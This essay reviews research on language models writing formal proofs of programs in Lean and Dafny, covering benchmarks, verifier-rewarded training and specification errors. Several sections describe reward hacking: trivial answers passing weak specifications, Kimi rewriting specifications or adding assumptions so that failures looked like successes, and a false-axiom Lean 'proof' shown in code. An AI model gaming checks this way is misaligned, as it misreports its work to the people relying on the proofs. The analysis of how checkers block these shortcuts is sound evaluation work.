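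The table also understates what general models could do. Ordinary agents in Li and colleagues' study solved 59% to 72% of Verina once they could use Lean's feedback, and they wrote the programs as well as the proofs. A general model with suitable tools could therefore score about as well as a specially trained one.

### Spillover from general reasoning

General models may also have become better provers because they became better at reasoning and programming. In the toy model of tests and proofs, this would correspond to a high spillover, *s*. A proof agent makes a plan, tries a step, reads an error message and revises its work. Training on mathematics problems or coding tests can reward all of these habits.

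The records of EUREKA's runs fit this explanation. In proofs about programs, half of the model's reasoning came in the first third of a run. After that it mostly tested small variations in Lean, much as a programmer plans a change and then debugs it. GPT-6 Luna's improvement at higher effort also shows that reasoning longer can help. But a model trained on thousands of Lean proofs might work the same way, so these observations don't show how the model learned to work like this.

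The evidence therefore separates the effects of software and models fairly well, but it does not separate the possible reasons why models improved. Yao and Li and colleagues tested different procedures with the same model, while Serbanuta and colleagues compared models under a single procedure. Nobody has published a comparison of two large models that differ only in whether their training included Lean.

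Researchers could run a cheaper experiment by giving Kimi K2.7 Code the same Lean tools and Verina tasks before and after Surge AI's test-based training, and checking whether its proofs improved along with its coding. A large gain in proofs would be direct evidence that training a model to pass tests also improves its ability to write proofs.

### Answers the models may have seen

Contamination could account for some of the rise. Verina has been public since 2025, and *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) reports that 46 of its 189 tasks come with reference proofs. All 46 are in the easier half of the benchmark. A model that had memorised all of these proofs would still have needed proofs for 142 of the 188 tasks that EUREKA solved, although other people may have published some of those proofs.

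Serbanuta and colleagues have stronger evidence against memorisation, since no Lean proofs of their theorems existed before they ran the experiment. However, VeriContest's Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, and a newer model might have learned useful invariants from them. Claude's invariant for Reverse Integer is essentially the same as the one in the published Verus proof. The agent didn't have access to that proof during the run, but the model might have seen it in training, though it would still have had to write the Lean proof, which has a very different form. Possible exposure in training also slightly weakens the comparison between the two Haiku models, because the newer one had more opportunity to see the published proofs.

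New theorems are a better check. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a proof system built around Claude Fable 5. EasyProver proved or refuted every Verina task, so the researchers generated a new collection, AEGIS, by translating Rust solutions to LeetCode problems into Lean and having a model write statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%) within 30 minutes each.

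Factors other than memory may help explain the lower score. The success rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases but only 31.0% for explicit contracts, which suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. Some unproved statements may also be false, because a model wrote them and nobody had proved them beforehand. Still, proving more than a thousand new statements about translated programs is strong evidence of an ability to do more than recall published answers.

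### From functions to whole repositories

Proofs about larger projects remained much harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects based on real repositories. Across these projects, the agents had to write the missing functions and prove all 2,705 specifications. Each run was limited to 90 minutes.

| Model | Repositories completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 |
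| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 |

At extra-high effort GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. A repository has about 63 on average, so if failures were random and independent, the chance of completing an average repository would be

0.873^63 ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. GPT-5.5 completed 27 because its failures clustered in particular repositories. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications there often depended on the same few missing invariants. In the repositories that agents did complete, nearly three quarters of the proof text consisted of helper lemmas, and almost every agent reused at least one lemma for several specifications.

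A longer time limit would probably have helped the weaker models. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had written no proof for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved, and both were still writing when time ran out. GPT-5.5 had more often attempted a proof that failed. None of these models is as recent as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, so the results may already understate what the best models can do.

Programmers also reorganise code that has already been proved correct, which can break the proof. Mandiga and Li moved part or all of a program into a helper function without changing what it did. Only 13% to 27% of the proofs from three specialised provers still worked unchanged, as did 4.3% of the reference proofs supplied with Verina. For example, a proof may begin by expanding the function's definition, which now contains only a call to the helper. Many repairs were simple, though. Changing a single name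 fixed 58 of the 85 broken prover proofs where this kind of edit was possible. If a capable model can write a new proof for about a dollar, fragile proofs may be more an inconvenience than a serious obstacle.

A missing specification is harder to work around. Most of these benchmarks supply one, but ordinary software projects rarely do. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a specification from a plain-English description, then produce a program that a verifier accepts. They used 400 short tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. With the researchers' best method, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 65.5% of the tasks. When Claude received a correct specification instead, the verifier accepted 91% to 100% of its programs, depending on the language.

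C had the largest gap between verified programs and complete specifications. The verifier accepted 77 of 100 programs against the model's own specifications, but only 31 of those specifications covered everything in the description. The proofs for the other 46 programs were valid but covered only part of what the user had asked for.

### The fourth premise and the closing window

The prediction that models would get better at tests without getting better at proofs has failed for small programs. Haiku 5.5 proved theorems that Haiku 4.5 could not under the same procedure, so something in its development almost certainly built its ability to generate proofs. If that was training on tests, the argument's third premise is wrong. If it was Lean data, mathematics or general reasoning, the fourth premise is wrong, because training on something other than tests built the ability. The argument needs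 both premises, though the evidence doesn't show which one is wrong.

The argument that proof generation is falling further behind code generation is more plausible for large projects. Finishing 27 of 43 repositories is far below the near-perfect scores on single functions, and writing a good specification remains a separate difficulty. But Vero doesn't report how the same agents would have scored on those repositories if only tests had counted, so it shows that large proofs are hard without showing that the gap is growing.

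Amrollahi and colleagues also warned that developers had limited time to train the two abilities together. So far, starting late doesn't seem to have done much harm. Scores on Verina rose from 20% or less to nearly 100% within about a year, partly through better procedures, and targeted training taught an 8-billion-parameter model to verify programs. Earlier training on proofs might have produced better results on whole repositories by now, but nobody has run an experiment to test this.

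PutnamBench partly supports the argument of Amrollahi and colleagues. If competition over its scores led developers to train general models on Lean, then benchmark targets do shape training, as their first premise holds. The same evidence would count against their fourth premise, since the reward for proofs would have come from outside coding leaderboards. It would also suggest that their remedy can work, because developers would train for a published target that requires proofs. Developers of specialised provers do this openly, and it is a plausible guess that the developers of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek's general models do too.

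## Training on proofs and how specifications go wrong

Amrollahi and colleagues want developers to use proof checking to train models as well as to measure them. The model reads a formal specification and writes a program and a proof, and it earns the reward only if a proof checker accepts them. Researchers have trained models with such rewards since at least 2025, when *Re:Form* used Dafny's verifier to train models with up to 14 billion parameters.

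### One training run in Dafny

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, documents both a training run and what went wrong with it. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark. Each came with an English description, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. The model wrote eight solutions per problem, and each earned:

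- 1 if Dafny verified it;
- 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify;
- 0 otherwise, or if the model had changed the specification or switched verification off.

On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. That is not quite the share of programs verified, because programs that only compiled also earned something. If *v* is the share verified and all the others compiled, then

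v + 0.1(1 − v) = 0.581,

which gives v = 0.534. Dafny therefore verified between 53% and 58% of the programs.

Tan then read the model's solutions to five of the held-out problems and found that some had passed without the model having to work out an algorithm. The specification for a problem called Cowbell Packing required only that the result not be negative, so Dafny rightly accepted the model's answer, `result := 0`. In another problem, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function. The resulting program is correct, but writing it teaches a model very little. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such cases.

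To remove them, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the description, and how much of the answer they gave away. Only 1,149 passed. On these tasks the 7B model's held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell back to 0.097 by the end of training.

Harder tasks give this kind of training less to work with. The algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. If each of *K* attempts passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed group is

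1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

With eight attempts, this is 99% when *p* is 0.5 but only 8% when *p* is 0.01.

Tan next trained a 30B model, giving it up to four attempts per task and Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives the starting point as 9.7%, but that figure comes from the smaller model with a single attempt.) Much of the gain was in writing Dafny code that compiles. The share of responses that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%.

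The model hardly learned to repair a failed proof. Of 90 successes in a sample of held-out runs, 87 came on the first attempt. One of the other three involved a program that finds the largest element of an array. On its fourth attempt, the model found the same two-part invariant that the corrected largest-number program needs.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, dealt with the shortage of successes by rewarding partial proofs. When Dafny rejects a program, it reports which requirements it could not establish. The researchers compute Ω, the weighted share of a task's requirements that the verifier did establish. They fix the list of requirements in advance, so a model can't raise its score by setting itself easy ones. The score is

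s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V,

where *A* is 1 if the model altered the specification, *P* is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved, and *V* is 1 if the program verifies without either shortcut. Suppose the largest-number task has two equally weighted requirements, that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. The scores would be:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Corrected program, fully proved | 3 |
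| Faulty program, with only the second requirement proved | 0.5 |
| Faulty program, verified after deleting the first requirement | 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Faulty program, verified by assuming what it should prove | −2 |

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. In one type of task, the model had to add the missing proof to a correct program, and in the other, it had to write both the program and the proof. The table gives the share of held-out tasks that a 35B model completed.

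| Training | Proof only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The 93.5% score relied on a second model trained only to write proofs. Without that model, the score was 88.7%. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same tasks, which inflates the results for all the trained models. Partial credit still made a large difference when the model had to write everything.

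Imitation made the model worse here, but it produced most of the improvement in *Goedel-Code-Prover*. That model first learned from about 432,000 examples generated with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, and its developers describe the later reinforcement learning as a modest refinement. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for splitting a theorem into simpler lemmas. A false lemma can imply anything, so the software first tested each lemma on random inputs and discarded any split in which it found a counterexample.

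### Tests, proofs or both

These runs show that training on proofs improves a model's proofs, but not how it compares with training on tests. A short search found no study that trained the same base model separately on tests, on proofs and on both, then measured how well each version passed tests and wrote proofs.

The nearest is a further experiment by Ma and colleagues on *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that adds a proof task to each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the agent had to submit a patch for the real repository and a small Python model of the behaviour the issue calls for, with a proof about the model that a verifier called Nagini checks. Training rewarded both the patch and the verified model. The share of held-out issues whose patch passed the hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share with a complete proof from 76.1% to 88.1%.

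So a model can improve at both at the same time. But the agent had already trained on proofs, and the main results include no version trained on tests alone, so the proofs may have contributed nothing to the better patches. In a second run, without the helper model, the patches showed no clear upward trend.

The missing experiment would measure *s*, the spillover in the toy model of tests and proofs. Researchers would train one copy of a model on tests and another on proofs, using the same amount of training for each. They would then estimate *s* by dividing the first copy's gain in proof skill by the second's. A third copy trained on both would show how much test skill a developer gives up by adding proofs.

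### Incomplete and vacuous specifications

Cowbell Packing shows the main weakness of the remedy. The faulty largest-number program would also earn full reward if its specification required only that no element exceed the result.

A specification is incomplete if some wrong program satisfies it. A program that adds up the absolute values of all the numbers would also satisfy this specification, since no element can exceed that total. A single test on [1, 5, 2] would catch the error, because the program returns 8 instead of 5. A proof against an incomplete specification can therefore be weaker evidence of correctness than one ordinary test.

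A specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it, either because its postcondition is always true or because its precondition rules out every input. Vacuous specifications are a particular risk when the model writes the specification itself. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write Dafny specifications, gives no reward for annotations such as `ensures true`. Without that rule, an empty specification that verifies could earn more reward than a meaningful one that fails verification.

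Specifications can also be too strict. If the largest-number specification doesn't exclude the empty list, no program can satisfy it, because the result must be an element of the list and an empty list has none. A model trained on that task would get no reward however well it programmed.

### The CLEVER audit

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) measured how common such errors are in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. A model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. The researchers ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and asked them to report any task that an error made impossible.

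They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. The table lists some of the most common errors and illustrates each with the largest-number task.

| Error | Entries | The same mistake in the largest-number task |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the description | 21 | Asks for the largest absolute value |
| "And" where the author meant "if" | 15 | "The list is non-empty and the result is in it", which is false for an empty list |
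| Missing parentheses | 12 | Checks the result only when it is in the list |
| Leaves out a requirement | 8 | Omits that the result must be in the list |

The parentheses error is easy to miss. Suppose the author means that *r* is in the list and that every *x* in the list is at most *r*, but writes:

```lean
∀ x, r ∈ xs ∧ x ∈ xs → x ≤ r
```

Lean groups "and" before "implies", so this requires x ≤ r only if r is in the list. Any result outside the list satisfies it, including the faulty program's answer of 0 for [-3, -1].

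Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed entries. Claude produced proofs for 34 of them, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. These proofs would have counted as successes on a leaderboard. The programs may well be correct, but a proof against a flawed specification doesn't establish that. In a rough classification by Sosso and colleagues, Claude produced proofs for 13 of the 17 entries whose error made the specification too weak, compared with 21 of the other 64.

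Comparing a model's specification with the reference exposed far more errors, but this check was also flawed. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Suppose one specification requires the largest number in a list and another requires the smallest, and neither excludes the empty list. No program can satisfy either, because an empty list has no largest or smallest number, so a model could prove them equivalent. Claude produced two proofs of this kind during the audit.

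### How checkers block shortcuts

A checker must also confirm that the model proved the original statement, because Lean offers several ways to avoid doing so. For example, the command `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile. CLEVER's grader rejects any submission that contains it.

A model can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

```lean
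axiom shortcut : False

theorem largest_correct (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    largest xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ largest xs :=
  shortcut.elim
```

Anything follows from a false statement, so Lean's kernel accepts this "proof" for the faulty program. A grader therefore has to check which axioms a proof uses and allow only Lean's standard ones.

The remaining shortcut is to change the theorem. If the model adds the assumption that every number in the list is at least 0, it can prove the faulty program correct without `sorry` or a new axiom. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi sometimes added assumptions or rewrote fixed specifications, which made failures look like successes. Sosso and colleagues then compared the protected parts of each file with the original and restored any that Kimi had changed.

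These checks are mechanical and reliable, but none of them would have caught `result := 0` in Cowbell Packing, because the model gave a valid proof without changing the specification.

### Whether proofs are harder to game

Amrollahi and colleagues accept that models could learn to exploit proofs as they exploit tests, but argue that there are far fewer ways to do it. Lean's kernel applies fixed rules, so a model would have to find either a kernel bug, which is rare, or a specification that fails to capture what people want. They consider only flawed specifications a practical danger.

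They also argue that specifications are easier to review than tests. A specification is a single written statement with one meaning, so reviewers can disagree only about whether it is the right one. With a test suite, reviewers have to infer the intended rule from examples.

The CLEVER audit supports part of this. Reviewers found the errors and the benchmark's creators agreed, which suggests that specifications are clear enough to settle such disputes. But that clarity helps only if somebody reviews the specifications thoroughly. Half of these were wrong even though people had written them for a published benchmark, and an earlier check that tested them on generated inputs had flagged only 18.

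It is hard to say whether specifications fail more often than test suites, because Rajan counted tasks whose tests a model could exploit, while the CLEVER figure includes specifications that are too strict, which reject correct programs rather than accept wrong ones. Specifications that are too weak matter most for reward hacking. If a specification is sound and the checker blocks the shortcuts above, a wrong program cannot pass. No finite test suite can guarantee this for programs with unlimited inputs.

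### Cost, disagreement and saturation

The most obvious objection is that specifications take a lot of work to write. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that each one only has to be written once per benchmark and can be reused for every model. They estimate that people could write 100 specifications for SWE-bench tasks by hand, and that automation would make 1,000 feasible.

*SWE-Proof* covers 500 issues, which suggests that they were right about the numbers. But its specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 28 for the examples that Amrollahi and colleagues wrote. In 137 of the 500 tasks, the Nagini version also relies on assumptions about code that the fix does not change. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real software.

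The verified model can also differ from the code in the repository. Before the joint training on proofs and patches, 76.1% of the agent's submissions had a complete proof, but only 59.6% had a patch that passed the tests. So at least 16.5% of submissions combined a complete proof with a failing patch. Some of those patches may have been correct, since SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests, but a leaderboard based only on proofs would have counted any incorrect ones as successes.

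Another objection is that there is no agreement on what much software should do. *The Verification Horizon* argues that people often can't state everything they want until they see a result that violates it. Even among CLEVER's small problems, 13 entries had reference specifications that differed from the models', although both were reasonable readings of the description. One problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without stating whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

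Tests are subject to the same uncertainty, because whoever writes them must also choose one interpretation. A specification at least puts that choice in writing. But there may be no useful way to specify a web page's appearance formally.

Proof benchmarks also saturate, although Amrollahi and colleagues present them as a way to keep measuring progress after tests stop being useful. In CLEVER's original evaluation, only one of 161 entries was solved, while the best agent in the audit completed 96% of the feasible ones using its own specifications. About a month after *SWE-Proof* appeared, the 35B model verified every held-out task that asked only for the Python model and its proof. A saturated proof benchmark can no longer rank models, but its proofs still guarantee more than a perfect test score does.

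### Proof tasks on coding leaderboards

Amrollahi and colleagues' proposal to add proof tasks to coding leaderboards looks practical for small programs, where the tasks, checkers and capable models already exist. Benchmark builders mainly need to test the specifications before using them. They can do this by checking whether each specification rejects an output known to be wrong. The incomplete largest-number specification accepts 0 as the answer for [-3, -1], which reveals the missing requirement. VeriContest already includes wrong outputs for this purpose.

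Leaderboards should also keep ordinary tests alongside the proofs. Tests on the finished software can catch a mistaken specification, a poor translation into the proof language, or faults in code that the proof doesn't cover.

Amrollahi and colleagues also want leaderboards to report how much test-passing code remains unproved. This would help buyers, but they divide by all tasks, including those where the program failed its tests. On VeriBench, GPT-5.1 looks better than Claude (28% against 39%) only because fewer of its programs passed the tests. Dividing by the programs that passed gives 98% for both.

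The result also depends on how much help and time the model gets, as Yao's experiments with GPT-5.4 showed. A leaderboard would need to fix the tools and report the cost, preferably with results at several budgets. It should also limit the programs' running time, because otherwise a model could reduce its unproved share by writing slow programs that are easy to prove correct.
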